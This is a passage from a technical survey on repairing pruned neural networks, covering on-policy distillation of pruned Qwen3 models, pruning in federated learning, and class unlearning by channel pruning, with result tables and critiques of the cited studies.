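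Other abilities survive pruning but no longer show in the model's top-ranked output. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B with Wanda and asked it the same questions in open and multiple-choice form. Of the questions it had answered correctly in both forms before pruning, the pruned model could answer 28% only as multiple choice. In these cases, the first token of the correct answer typically ranked third or fourth in probability. When the model always wrote the likeliest token, pruning lowered its accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%. When a question counted as solved if any of ten sampled answers was right, accuracy fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%.

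Longer answers follow this pattern only in part. In *ShortOPD*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed four of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B. The pruned model solved 49% of GSM8K problems in one attempt and 91% in 64 attempts, while the original solved 88% in one. On HumanEval, though, 64 attempts raised the pruned model's score only from 2.7% to 20.1%, compared with the original's 75%. Repeated sampling also doesn't replace recovery, because someone still has to identify the correct answer.

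### Training on the pruned model's own answers

On-policy distillation addresses the mismatch between training and use by letting the pruned model write its own training text. ("Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for a model's way of choosing what to do next.) One step of the procedure in *ShortOPD* runs as follows:

1. The pruned model writes eight answers to each prompt.
2. The unpruned original reads these answers and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position.
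3. Training moves the pruned model's probabilities towards the original's.

The next step uses new answers from the updated model. If the updated model makes a mistake early in an answer, the original model's probabilities show how to continue from there. The method needs only prompts, not correct answers.

Let p be the original's probabilities at some position, q the pruned model's, and m their average. The loss is the average over all positions of

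D(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is zero when p and q are equal and never exceeds log 2, so one very bad prediction cannot dominate training. To save memory, the calculation keeps the original model's 100 most likely tokens and groups the rest together.

Training a heavily pruned model on its own long answers wastes time at first, because the model tends to get stuck repeating itself. With nine layers removed from Qwen3-4B, 84% of its answers to test prompts ended in a loop. After enough repetition, the original model also predicts that the loop will continue, so the two models' predictions differ little and the pruned model has little to learn from. The average divergence between them was 0.0014 on repeated tokens and 0.051 on ordinary ones.

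Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust the maximum answer length, H, after every training step. They track the share of answers that end in a loop, the share that reach the limit without looping, and the average length before any loop begins, all smoothed over recent steps. The target length depends on these measurements:

- If more than 45% of answers loop, the target is 1.15 times the average usable length, or H if that is smaller.
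- If fewer than 20% loop and more than 10% reach the limit without looping, the target is 1.25 × H.
- Otherwise, the target is H.

The next limit is 0.7 × the current limit + 0.3 × the target, rounded to a multiple of 16 and kept between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. For example, if the current limit is 2,048 and the average usable length is 800, the target is 920 and the next limit is 1,712. In one run, the limit fell to 1,024 while loops were common and later returned to 2,048.

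The adjustable limit cut training time to 8.5 hours, compared with 11.1 hours for a fixed limit of 2,048 tokens and 35.9 hours for 8,192. Its average score was 48.5, slightly below the roughly 49.6 and 50.2 of the two fixed limits, so the gains over other recovery methods come from on-policy distillation, not from the adjustable limit.

### How much on-policy distillation restores

Zhang and colleagues compared recovery methods on Qwen3-4B with nine layers removed. All the methods used the same mix of mathematics, code and general prompts for 710 training steps. The writing average covers eight tests on a scale of 0 to 100, and the multiple-choice average covers four.

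| Recovery method | GSM8K | HumanEval | Writing average | Multiple-choice average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 0.0% | 5.7 | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the dataset's answers | 25.9% | 26.8% | 21.2 | 74.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the original's answers | 32.8% | 29.9% | 28.6 | 70.8% |
| Ordinary distillation | 29.3% | 29.3% | 30.5 | 74.4% |
| ShortOPD | 62.7% | 43.9% | 48.5 | 67.6% |
| Unpruned model | 88.1% | 75.0% | 75.2 | 76.7% |

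Ordinary fine-tuning has the highest recovered share on multiple choice, at 94%, and ShortOPD has the lowest, at 71%. The order reverses on writing, where ordinary fine-tuning recovers 22% and ShortOPD 62%, so a developer who looked only at multiple-choice results would choose the model that writes worst.

ShortOPD restored about two-thirds of the original model's writing score after one pass through the prompts, and 74% after three. Zhang and colleagues also describe the result as about nine times the score before recovery, but this ratio means little because half of the writing tests are scored from 1 to 10, so even a useless model averages 5 out of 100.

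The budgets match in prompts and training steps, but ShortOPD uses more computation because it also generates eight answers per prompt. Its lead over ordinary distillation was 6 to 9 points instead of 18 when Zhang and colleagues pruned by narrowing the layers, whether or not they also removed a few.

On-policy distillation may add less after a good supervised stage. *ReCal* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) removed about a quarter of Qwen3-8B's weights by narrowing its feed-forward layers. When a version of Wanda chose the channels, fine-tuning on the original model's answers raised the average on six tests from 9.7% to 33.8%, and on-policy distillation then raised it only to 35.5%. The original model averaged 51.3%. The same second stage added 4.5 points on a 4-billion-weight model.

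Jiang and colleagues found that the 20% of tokens pruning affected most accounted for about 82% of the initial divergence from the original model, and for 69% of the divergence that remained after both stages of recovery. Giving these tokens more weight when choosing which channels to remove raised the 8-billion-parameter model's final score on competition mathematics from 41.7% to 48.5%. However, scores on following instructions fell in all eight comparisons, so protecting one ability can weaken another.

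Reinforcement learning also trains on the model's own answers, but it rewards only correct ones, which a badly damaged model hardly ever produces. Zhang and colleagues compared ShortOPD with two common algorithms, PPO and GRPO, on the same 29,585 mathematics and code prompts.

| Model and method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, PPO | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
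| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, ShortOPD | 58.7% | 38.0% | 41.5% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, PPO | 14.8% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, ShortOPD | 76.9% | 39.6% | 40.2% | 42.4% |

GRPO learns by comparing several answers to the same prompt. The pruned 4-billion-weight model solved 1.1% of GSM8K problems, so only about 9% of groups of eight independent attempts would contain a correct answer. The other groups would contain only wrong answers, leaving GRPO nothing to compare. Reinforcement learning can help once the model has partly recovered. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, reinforcement learning raised a fine-tuned Mistral's GSM8K score from 40% to 61% of the original model's, although accuracy fell sharply when training ran too long.

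### Abilities missing from the recovery prompts

On-policy distillation mostly restores the abilities that its prompts exercise. Zhang and colleagues repeated the recovery of the 4-billion-weight model, each time leaving out one kind of prompt and adding more of the others to keep the total number the same.

| Recovery prompts | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP | Writing average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
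| All three kinds | 62.7% | 42.0% | 43.9% | 49.8% | 48.5 |
| No mathematics | 8.0% | 6.0% | 28.7% | 43.2% | 30.5 |
| No code | 58.5% | 33.4% | 0.6% | 2.3% | 35.0 |
| No general instructions | 54.2% | 28.8% | 48.2% | 50.2% | 39.0 |

Without code prompts in its recovery training, the pruned model regained most of its mathematical ability but almost none of its programming ability. When mathematics prompts were left out instead, it lost most of its mathematical ability and some of its programming ability. The unpruned original could do both in each case, but the pruned model learned little of an ability from it unless the training prompts covered that ability.

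### Recovered scores without recovered representations

A pruned model can also regain accuracy without returning to the original's way of processing text. In *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) pruned Gemma-4-12B by 40% or 50% and retrained it by on-policy distillation from the unpruned model. They then checked whether its internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token, had moved back towards the original's.

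Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), starts with a table of how similar each token's representation is to every other token's. With K_P as the centred table for the pruned model and K_O as the one for the original,

CKA = tr(K_P K_O) / √(tr(K_P²) tr(K_O²))

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A value of 1 means that the two models arrange the tokens in the same pattern, even if one pattern is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other. The table shows CKA at the last hidden layer.

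| Pruning and task | Original | Pruned | Recovered | CKA, pruned → recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, science questions | 52.66% | 42.41% | 45.76% | 0.856 → 0.851 |
| 40%, tool use | 51.55% | 47.42% | 56.70% | 0.757 → 0.742 |
| 50%, science questions | 52.66% | 40.24% | 46.55% | 0.792 → 0.799 |
| 50%, tool use | 51.55% | 51.55% | 60.82% | 0.666 → 0.541 |

The last row has the largest change in CKA but is weak evidence about recovery, because pruning had not lowered the tool-use score. The improvement came from training on the task, and the test has only 97 questions. The science results are better evidence. At 50% pruning, about half the lost accuracy returned while CKA hardly changed.

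Liu, Chen and colleagues contrast this with quantisation, where accuracy and CKA rose together, but the contrast is weak because CKA rose by only about 0.01. In a more informative experiment, they added a penalty that forced a quantised model's representations away from the original's, lowering CKA from 0.99 to 0.33. The model still gained 6.7 points on science questions, compared with 8.3 without the penalty. They take the difference as evidence that similar representations help, but most of the gain evidently did not depend on that similarity. They did not run this experiment on a pruned model.

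In the two-weight example, recovery likewise moved the surviving weight further from its original value, because that best reproduced the lost output. A recovered model is therefore better understood as a new model trained to match some of the original's behaviour. Its abilities need separate tests, including tests of the text it writes, and analyses of the original's internal workings may not apply to it.

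## Recovery in federated models pruned to save memory and communication

In the repairs described so far, whoever prunes the model also has the data to retrain it. In federated learning, only the clients hold the data, so the server can prune the model but usually can't retrain it. Recovery takes further federated rounds, which require more communication and often involve only some of the clients. The best weights to keep may also differ between clients with different data. But pruning matters more in federated learning, because a phone or small computer may not have enough memory to train the full model.

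A server with suitable public data can do part of the recovery. *FedSODA* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) removes similar layers from a language model on the server and uses public data to distil the full model into the shortened one. The server repeats the distillation at intervals while clients train small LoRA adapters in the last layers on their private data. But medical or financial records may have no close public substitute, so most methods leave recovery to the clients.

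### How PruneFL revises its mask

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Model Pruning Enables Efficient Federated Learning on Edge Devices*, proposed PruneFL, which prunes a model from the start of federated training instead of waiting until training ends. It works as follows:

1. One client, ideally a powerful and trusted one, trains and prunes the model on its own data until the model's size settles.
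2. All the clients then train the pruned model in ordinary federated rounds of five local steps each, exchanging only the surviving weights with the server.
3. During these rounds, each client also adds up the squared slope of the loss for every weight, including the pruned ones.
4. Every 50 rounds, the clients send these sums to the server, which chooses a new mask. Training then continues with the new mask.

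The new mask can restore weights as well as remove them. A training step with learning rate η lowers the loss by roughly η times the sum of the squared slopes of the weights in use, so weights with steep slopes are worth having. But each extra weight also makes a round take longer. The server therefore looks for the set of weights M that gives the fastest improvement per second:

Γ(M) = Σ g_j² / (c + Σ t_j)

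Both sums run over the weights in M, where g_j is the slope for weight j, t_j is the time it adds to a round, and c is the fixed time that every round takes. Suppose the squared slopes of the weights already in M total 12 and a round takes 6 seconds, so Γ is 2. A pruned weight with a squared slope of 0.003 that would add 0.001 seconds has a ratio of 3, which is above Γ, so it returns. If its squared slope were 0.001, its ratio would be 1 and it would stay out.

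An important weight that has finished training has a gradient near zero, so pruning by gradient alone could remove it. PruneFL therefore protects the largest weights. At first it can remove only the smallest 30% of the nonzero weights, and this share halves every 10,000 rounds, so the mask changes less as training continues.

Collecting the squared gradients takes little extra work because the software already computes gradients for the pruned weights. Sending them takes about as much data as sending the full model, but this happens only once every 50 rounds. If the model keeps 16% of its weights, total traffic is about 17% of an unpruned model's.

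### Accuracy, size and time

Jiang and colleagues ran PruneFL for 15,000 rounds with ten clients on three image datasets. They divided FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, by writer, which made the clients' data non-IID. The clients' data was IID for the other two datasets, one of which was ImageNet-100, the first 100 classes of ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | Clients' data | Weights kept | Unpruned accuracy | PruneFL accuracy |
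|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, small convolutional network | non-IID | 16% | 85.49% | 84.82% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | IID | about 22% | 86.98% | 86.02% |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 | IID | 84% | 77.88% | 78.07% |

The VGG-11 figure follows from the densities of its layers. The ResNet-18 result provides little evidence about recovery because PruneFL could remove few weights.

The first two networks lost less than a percentage point of accuracy and became much smaller. On FEMNIST, with training times measured on Raspberry Pi computers, PruneFL reached 80% accuracy in 4.8 hours and 85% in 16.7 hours, while the unpruned model took 14.3 and 52.4 hours. Most of the time saved was in communication. When Jiang and colleagues reduced the model to the lowest density they timed, communication time fell from 35.9 seconds a round to 1.0, and computation time fell from 11.2 seconds to 6.3.

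Both stages of pruning helped. Pruning only at the first client kept the model from reaching the best accuracy, presumably because one client's data gave a poor mask for the clients as a whole. Skipping that first stage made training slower.

PruneFL never prunes a fully trained model, so its recovered share cannot be calculated. Its 250 local training steps between mask revisions both repair the damage from the latest pruning and continue the original training. Comparing the finished model with the unpruned control shows only how far it falls short of that control.

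### A successor tested on a language model

PruneFL discards the clients' squared gradients each time it revises the mask, then starts collecting them again. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *FedRTS* that masks chosen from recent information alone become unstable, especially when few clients take part and their data differ. Their method instead keeps a record for every weight throughout training.

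The record is a beta distribution, a probability distribution over numbers between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). At each revision, the server draws a random number from every weight's distribution and keeps the weights with the highest draws. It then updates the distributions with a score X:

α ← α + 10X, β ← β + 10(1 − X)

For a weight in use, X is the average of two numbers. The first is 1 if the weight is among the largest in the averaged model and 0 otherwise. The second is the share of clients in whose own models it is among the largest. If a weight is among the largest in the averaged model and in the models of six out of ten equally sized clients, X is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, so α rises by 8 and β by 2. One unusual group of clients can therefore change a weight's chance of being kept, but can't alone decide whether it is kept.

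A pruned weight can return to the model if its gradient is among the largest in magnitude on enough clients. Each client sends only the positions of its largest gradients, not their values, which reduces communication.

Huang and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 32 million weights on short, simple stories. Ten of 100 clients took part in each of 500 rounds, and the server revised the mask every ten rounds until round 300.

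| Weights kept | Perplexity | Accuracy | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no pruning) | 20.56 | 43.87% | 260 MB |
| 50% | 18.54 | 44.22% | 139 MB |
| 30% | 18.56 | 44.05% | 86 MB |
| 20% | 19.93 | 43.33% | 60 MB |

With 30% of the weights, the model had lower perplexity than the unpruned control and used a third as much communication. The choice of mask mattered a lot at this size. A model pruned with FedDST, an earlier method with almost identical communication, had a perplexity of 24.46 with 30% of the weights and 26.49 with 20%. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues report a 5.1% accuracy gain over the best of five earlier methods, which included PruneFL.

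The pruned model's lead over the unpruned model can't be recovery, because the unpruned model had lost nothing. Pruning may have acted as a regulariser, but accuracy differed by only about half a point at most, so the two measures give different estimates of how much it helped. The last 200 rounds resemble ordinary recovery training because the mask is fixed. But as with PruneFL, the results are for the finished model and don't separate out the share due to recovery.

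### One mask or many

Clients can produce a shared pruning mask without any training. In *Exploring Federated Pruning for Large Language Models*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 64 clients two passages of text each. Each client ran Wanda on its own passages and sent its mask to the server, which removed the weights with the most votes for removal. With half the weights of LLaMA-3-8B removed, perplexity was 11.02, compared with 11.00 when the server pruned using all the passages and 11.39 when each client pruned alone. Voting layer by layer, with the server reporting back after each layer, took many more messages and did no better.

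All the passages came from the same web-text collection, so the clients' votes were unlikely to differ much. The vote only chooses weights, and Guo and colleagues included no recovery training to close the gap with the unpruned model's perplexity of 7.46.

If clients keep separate masks, their models have different shapes, and as *CA-HFP* (2026) points out, the server can't average them until it has put each one back into the full model's layout, with zeros for the pruned weights. Counting those zeros shrinks the averaged weight. If two clients have values of 0.3 and 0.5 for a weight and a third has pruned it, the plain average is 0.27, while the average over the clients that kept it is 0.4. Guo and colleagues tested the equivalent of plain averaging by shrinking each surviving weight according to the votes against it, and perplexity rose from 11.02 to 11.75.

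*FedASAP* (Bagri, Garg and Sundaresan, 2026) averages only the weights that clients have kept. It trains a separate model for each client hospital to outline tumours and other damage in brain scans. In each round after a warm-up period, a client trains for half its epochs, removes more filters, and spends the other half on recovery. The client first lists the filters whose activations and gradients suggest they matter least. A small classifier then uses seven statistics of each filter's activations to decide which ones to remove. The server records which filters each client has removed and sends back only the parts of the model that client still uses.

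FedASAP's finished models had 45% fewer parameters on one dataset and 73% fewer on the other. Their Dice scores, which measure the overlap between predicted and true outlines on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.796 and 0.743, better than those of the competing methods. These scores reflect the explicit recovery phase, the training before each pruning step and what each client gained from the others through averaging.

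With large language models, pruning can be temporary. *Memory-Efficient Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models via Layer Pruning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for devices with 4 to 12 gigabytes of memory, whereas fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B with LoRA takes 26.9 gigabytes. For each device, the method sorts the model's layers into as many groups as the device's memory allows, putting layers that behave alike together, and gives the device one layer from each group. The device trains LoRA adapters for its layers, and the server combines the adapters in the full model.

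On the 13-billion-weight LLaMA-2, this method raised the average score on four tests from 41.0% to 52.1%, while unpruned LoRA training with no memory limit reached 48.6%. On the 7-billion-weight model, the method took 1.9 hours instead of 2.6 and sent 3.5 gigabytes instead of 5.0. Wu and colleagues suggest that training fewer layers at a time disturbs the model's existing knowledge less. However, the gain is new learning rather than recovery, since the full model never lost its layers.

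### When clients hold different data

The two-weight example from the first section shows how differences between clients can limit recovery. Suppose two clients have equal amounts of data, and the cross term between the weights is 0.8 on one client's data and 0 on the other's. After w₂ is pruned, the best value of w₁ is 1.4 for the first client and 1 for the second. The best shared value is 1.2, which lowers the average added loss from 0.125 to 0.105. Separate values would lower it to 0.085, so sharing one model halves the recovery.

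If both clients had the same mixture of data, with a cross term of 0.4, the shared model would also settle on 1.2 with an added loss of 0.105, but neither client could do better alone. By this reasoning, non-IID clients have more to gain from a final recovery stage on their own devices.

The experimental evidence fits this but doesn't isolate recovery. *CA-AFP* (2026), which groups similar clients before pruning, found that fine-tuning the pruned models locally improved accuracy in all its tests and required no communication. In a comparison without this fine-tuning, when clients' data differed moderately or strongly, pruning methods with one shared model scored well below both *CA-AFP* and unpruned methods that group clients. Grouping may explain much of that gap, since the weaker methods lacked it. Huang and colleagues found that FedRTS had its clearest advantage when clients' data differed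 most, but they were comparing ways of choosing a mask rather than testing recovery. PruneFL's IID and non-IID tests used different datasets and networks, so comparing them doesn't settle the question either.

Averaging alone can also lower a client's accuracy, so pruning on a fixed schedule is risky. *FedKLPR* (2025), a system for recognising the same person in images from different cameras, lets a client prune only if its training accuracy is high enough and has not dropped much since the previous round. If pruning then lowers accuracy too much, the client undoes it and waits for further training.

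### Keeping weights from the server

Clients can also prune their updates for privacy. A server that follows the training procedure correctly may still try to reconstruct a client's images or text from the weights the client sends back. Pruning gives the server less information, but removing enough weights to protect the data can damage the model.

Chu, Yang and colleagues, in *PriPrune*, separate what the client sends from what it keeps. Each client first applies the mask from an ordinary method such as PruneFL, then a second, private mask:

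weights sent = w ⊙ m_base ⊙ m_defence

The defence mask removes weights from the update a client sends, but the client keeps those weights and continues to train them in later rounds. Chu and colleagues call this pseudo-pruning. If a client's surviving weights are 0.6, −0.2 and 0.9 and the defence mask removes the third, the server receives 0.6, −0.2 and 0, but the client still has 0.9, so it doesn't have to relearn what that weight contributed.

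This weakens the usual trade-off between privacy and accuracy, because a client can withhold more weights while keeping them in its own model. The trade-off remains because the shared model still lacks whatever those weights would have added to the average. During training, each client therefore adjusts the share of weights it withholds to balance accuracy against privacy.

On FEMNIST, adding the defence to PruneFL improved privacy by 45.5% with no loss of accuracy. Chu and colleagues tested attacks that use the update from a single round, so a server that combined updates from many rounds might learn more. Withholding weights, like soft pruning, is poorly suited to making a federated model forget something.

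## Removing one class from a federated image classifier

Wang and colleagues used pruning to make federated models lose the ability to recognise a chosen class of image, whereas the pruning in the previous section aimed to shrink federated models while preserving their abilities. They describe their method as the first use of channel pruning to guide unlearning. They had in mind a service provider whose users mostly want a category of data deleted, for privacy or legal reasons.

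The server holds no images, so it can't see which channels respond to the unwanted class. The clients take the measurements instead:

1. Each client runs its own images through the trained model. For every image and channel, it sets negative outputs to zero and averages the rest over the image, which gives one activation.
2. The client averages these activations by class and sends the server a table with a row for each class and a column for each channel. The images stay on the device.
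3. The server averages the clients' tables and scores every channel for the unwanted class.
4. The server removes the highest-scoring channels from all the layers at once.
5. The clients drop the unwanted class from their training data and run ordinary federated rounds on the pruned model until accuracy on the other classes reaches a target.

### Scoring the channels

The score, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), comes from text search. A word is a good guide to a document's subject if it appears often in that document and rarely in others. Wang and colleagues treat a channel as a word and a class as a document. For channel j and unwanted class u,

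TF = A_uj / Σ_k A_uk

IDF = log((1 + C) / (1 + n_j))

score = TF × IDF

Here A_uj is channel j's average activation on class u, and the sum runs over all channels in the layer. C is the number of classes, and n_j is the number of classes on which channel j is at least as active as the layer's average channel.

Suppose a server is removing the truck class from a ten-class model, and one layer of the model has four channels. The layer's average activation on truck images is 2.5.

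| Channel | Activation on trucks | TF | Classes with at least average activation | IDF | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.4 | all ten | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0.3 | trucks and cars | 1.30 | 0.39 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | cats | 1.70 | 0.34 |
| D | 1 | 0.1 | five kinds of animal | 0.61 | 0.06 |

Channel A responds most strongly to trucks, but it is active for every class, so it scores zero and the rule keeps it. The rule removes channel B first, which also hurts the recognition of cars. Channel C mainly responds to cats but scores nearly as high as B, because the IDF depends only on how many classes activate a channel, not on whether trucks are among them. The rule can therefore remove channels that matter mostly to other classes.

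### Accuracy before and after recovery

Wang and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 among 100 clients, 25 of which took part in each round. They tested four ResNets and four networks from the older VGG family, and removed the last class of each dataset, which in CIFAR-10 is trucks. The share of channels they cut ranged from 5% for ResNets on CIFAR-10 to 15% for VGG networks on CIFAR-100.

The smallest ResNet, ResNet20, originally recognised 91.50% of the trucks in CIFAR-10. That fell to 0% after pruning and was still 0% after recovery, as it was for every network in the comparison. The next table gives accuracy on the retained classes for some of these networks.

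| Dataset and network | Original | Pruned | Recovered | Retrained | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 83.33% | 20.79% | 86.40% | 86.33% | 105% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet56 | 84.02% | 11.11% | 86.42% | 86.38% | 103% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 83.53% | 11.11% | 89.72% | 89.62% | 109% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet20 | 50.01% | 5.38% | 57.17% | 57.11% | 116% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG19 | 52.15% | 1.02% | 58.78% | 58.96% | 113% |

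Pruning lowered ResNet20's accuracy on the retained CIFAR-10 classes by 62.54 points, and recovery raised it by 65.61, or 105% of the loss. Part of the 3.07-point excess comes from an easier task, since a model that no longer predicts trucks can't mistake a car for one. But this probably explains only some of the excess. The original ResNet20 got 16.67% of the retained images wrong, and if it had spread those errors evenly over the nine wrong labels, it would have mislabelled only about 1.9% of the retained images as trucks.

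On CIFAR-100, the easier task explains very little of the accuracy gain. By the same reasoning, removing one of 100 classes should add about half a point, but ResNet20 gained seven. The retrained network gained just as much, so the original had probably stopped training before it reached its best accuracy. Some of the apparent recovery is therefore ordinary training that the original never finished. Comparing with the retrained model is fairer, and gives a recovered share of 100.1% for ResNet20 on CIFAR-10.

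Recovery was also 8.9 to 11.0 times faster than retraining for ResNets on CIFAR-10 and 7.9 to 9.1 times faster for VGG networks. On CIFAR-100, the reported speedups were 9.9 and 8.4.

### What the surviving weights kept

After pruning, the accuracy of two of the CIFAR-10 networks on the nine classes they should have kept fell to exactly 11.11%, or one in nine. The test set has the same number of images in each class, so a network that labels every image as the same one of those nine classes would get this score. The 0% accuracy on trucks at this stage is therefore close to meaningless, because such a network would also score 0% on the other eight classes.

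The experiments on removing two classes show the same broad damage. To remove airplanes and trucks from ResNet20, the server pruned for one class and then for the other. The first round of pruning reduced combined accuracy on the two classes from 88.70% to 2.10%, so the model could recognise at most 4.2% of the images in the second class before the server had pruned any channels to remove that class.

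The near-zero accuracy on the other 99 CIFAR-100 classes is better evidence that the pruned channels were also used for those classes than that they were the most relevant to the target class, as Wang and colleagues take it to prove. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2023) similarly criticises pruning for one class because it leaves the parameters for the others incomplete.

Recovery took only roughly a tenth as long as retraining, however, so the surviving channels must still have held most of the features needed for the other classes. Much of the damage probably came from a mismatch between layers. Saikumar and Varghese repaired this kind of damage in a pruned ResNeXt-101, a large image classifier, raising its ImageNet accuracy from under 4.1% to 78.9% just by correcting the signal between layers. They had removed small individual weights, whereas Wang and colleagues removed whole channels,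 so the comparison is only suggestive. Refreshing the stored normalisation statistics before recovery would have tested this explanation with little computation.

Wang and colleagues also suggest that training is fast because removing the target class's channels reduces interference. They did not test this, and the inherited features seem sufficient to explain the speed.

The quick recovery casts doubt on whether the class was really unlearned. If a network can score at chance on nine classes while still holding most of what it needs to recognise them, a score of 0% on trucks doesn't show that it has lost what it needs to recognise trucks.

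### Clients with different mixtures of classes

The speedups above come from IID data. To create skew, Wang and colleagues split the clients into one group per class and sent each image to its own class's group with probability q, and otherwise to one of the other groups. With ten classes, q = 0.1 gives every group the same mixture of classes, and q = 1 gives each client images of only one class.

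The table shows results for ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 after removing the truck class. The competing Fisher method uses the curvature of the loss on the retained data to shift the weights, then adds noise to them.

| q | Rounds, pruning | Retained accuracy, pruning | Rounds, Fisher | Retained accuracy, Fisher | Truck accuracy, Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 113 | 80.13% | 610 | 80.00% | 22.47% |
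| 0.45 | 135 | 74.45% | 750 | 73.79% | 28.54% |
| 1.00 | 181 | 66.87% | 1,110 | 66.04% | 19.10% |

These runs used five local epochs per round, a different setup from the speedup tests, which may be why even the IID run ended at 80.13% instead of 86.40%. Wang and colleagues' claim that their method is insensitive to the data distribution holds for truck accuracy, which stayed at 0%. But at the highest skew, recovery needed 60% more rounds and final accuracy was 13 points lower.

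Pruning is probably not the main cause of the lower accuracy. The Fisher method damages the model in a different way, yet its final accuracy was within a point of pruning's at every level of skew. This suggests that training on skewed data limits accuracy for both methods. Results for the original and retrained models at each level would have settled this, but Wang and colleagues did not include them.

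*QuickDrop* (2023), which introduces a faster rival method, repeated the channel pruning on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network and ten clients holding very different data, and compared it with retraining. Accuracy on the retained classes was 11.58% after pruning and 73.96% after four recovery rounds, compared with 74.95% after 30 rounds of retraining. Pruning and recovery together were 7.1 times as fast as retraining, and recovery took 94% of the combined time. With 100 clients and a dataset of photographed house numbers, the pruned model reached 85.63% and the retrained one 88.39%, and pruning and recovery were 5.4 times as fast. These independent results support the claim of a large time saving, but give weaker support to the claim of no lost accuracy when clients' data differ.

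Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the unwanted class, did about as well as pruning in the ten-client test and took almost the same total time. It left retained accuracy at 48.69% before recovery and needed only two recovery rounds to reach 74.83%.

### Whether the choice of channels matters

Wang and colleagues compared their method with retraining and the Fisher method, but not with continued training alone or with removing randomly chosen channels. Their results therefore can't show how much the TF-IDF score contributes.

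*Update Selective Parameters* (2024) scored channels differently and also included a random control. It removed one channel at a time from a federated model and measured how much accuracy fell on the unwanted class, which was cars, the second class in CIFAR-10. It then cut 30% of the channels in a single layer, chosen in three ways, without recovery training.

| Channels removed | VGG11, cars | VGG11, other classes | ResNet20, cars | ResNet20, other classes |
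|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.60% | 75.90% | 87.10% | 80.48% |
| Random | 79.90% | 72.95% | 83.40% | 67.30% |
| Least important to cars | 93.20% | 62.02% | 85.56% | 46.37% |
| Most important to cars | 7.30% | 72.21% | 2.40% | 65.14% |

Pruning carefully chosen channels lowered accuracy on cars far more than pruning random ones, while the other classes lost about the same amount either way. In another ResNet20 layer, pruning the most important channels still left accuracy on cars at 38.50%, so the effect depends on which layer the server prunes. Because any cut of this size harms the retained classes, *Update Selective Parameters* recommends keeping all the channels. Its method trains only the influential ones, using retained images and deliberately mislabelled images of the unwanted class.

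Careful selection of weights may matter much less for what stays inside the network. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) tested SalUn, which also trains on wrong labels but changes only the weights with the steepest slopes on the unwanted class. The paper compared SalUn with changing an equal number of random weights and with changing all of them. Simple classifiers could recognise the forgotten class from the network's internal features equally well in all three cases. On CIFAR-10, they did so about 52 points better than with features from a retrained model. SalUn also selected much the same weights whichever class it was meant to remove. This shows that a score can look specific to a class and still have no effect on what the features retain, though it doesn't refute TF-IDF pruning, because SalUn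 prunes nothing.

### What 0% accuracy leaves open

A server could reduce a model's accuracy on trucks to 0% by forcing its final "truck" output to a very low value. The model would then never predict "truck", but its internal features would be unchanged. Recovery training also pushes the "truck" output down, because none of the training images are now labelled "truck".

A linear probe tests for this by freezing the network's internal layers and training a new final layer on all the original classes. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) applied it to several unlearning methods on CIFAR-10, though not to channel pruning. The paper also used a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to predict whether an example was in its training data. All the figures below are for the forgotten class, airplanes.

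| Model | Output accuracy | Attack success | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 81.1% | 98.2% |
| Retrained | 0% | 26.3% | 45.1% |
| SCRUB (distillation) | 0% | 40.2% | 46.0% |
| SSD (shrinks selected weights) | 0% | 4.9% | 70.2% |
| Amnesiac (trains on wrong labels) | 0% | 4.2% | 74.7% |
| POUR-P (acts on internal features) | 0% | 10.8% | 83.4% |

Even the retrained model scores 45.1%, far above the 10% expected from guessing, because features learned from other classes help to identify airplanes. An unlearned model should therefore score about the same, but SSD, the most similar of these methods to pruning, scores 25 points higher. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) found that output accuracy fell to nearly zero within the first few iterations of unlearning, while probe accuracy hardly changed.

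Wang and colleagues ran a membership inference attack on their recovered models and on retrained models. The success rates differed by 0.28 to 0.63 percentage points across four networks and the removal of one or two classes. This is useful evidence, but they report only the differences, and the two rates can also be close because the attack is weak against both models. Low attack success doesn't guarantee erasure either. SSD and Amnesiac have the lowest attack success in the table, well below the retrained model's, yet the probe recovers most of the forgotten class from both.

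Wang and colleagues showed that the recovered models behave much like retrained ones, with accuracy on individual classes differing by at most 0.59 points. None of these studies probed a channel-pruned model after recovery, so what the hidden layers still hold is an open question.

### Pruning single weights in medical models

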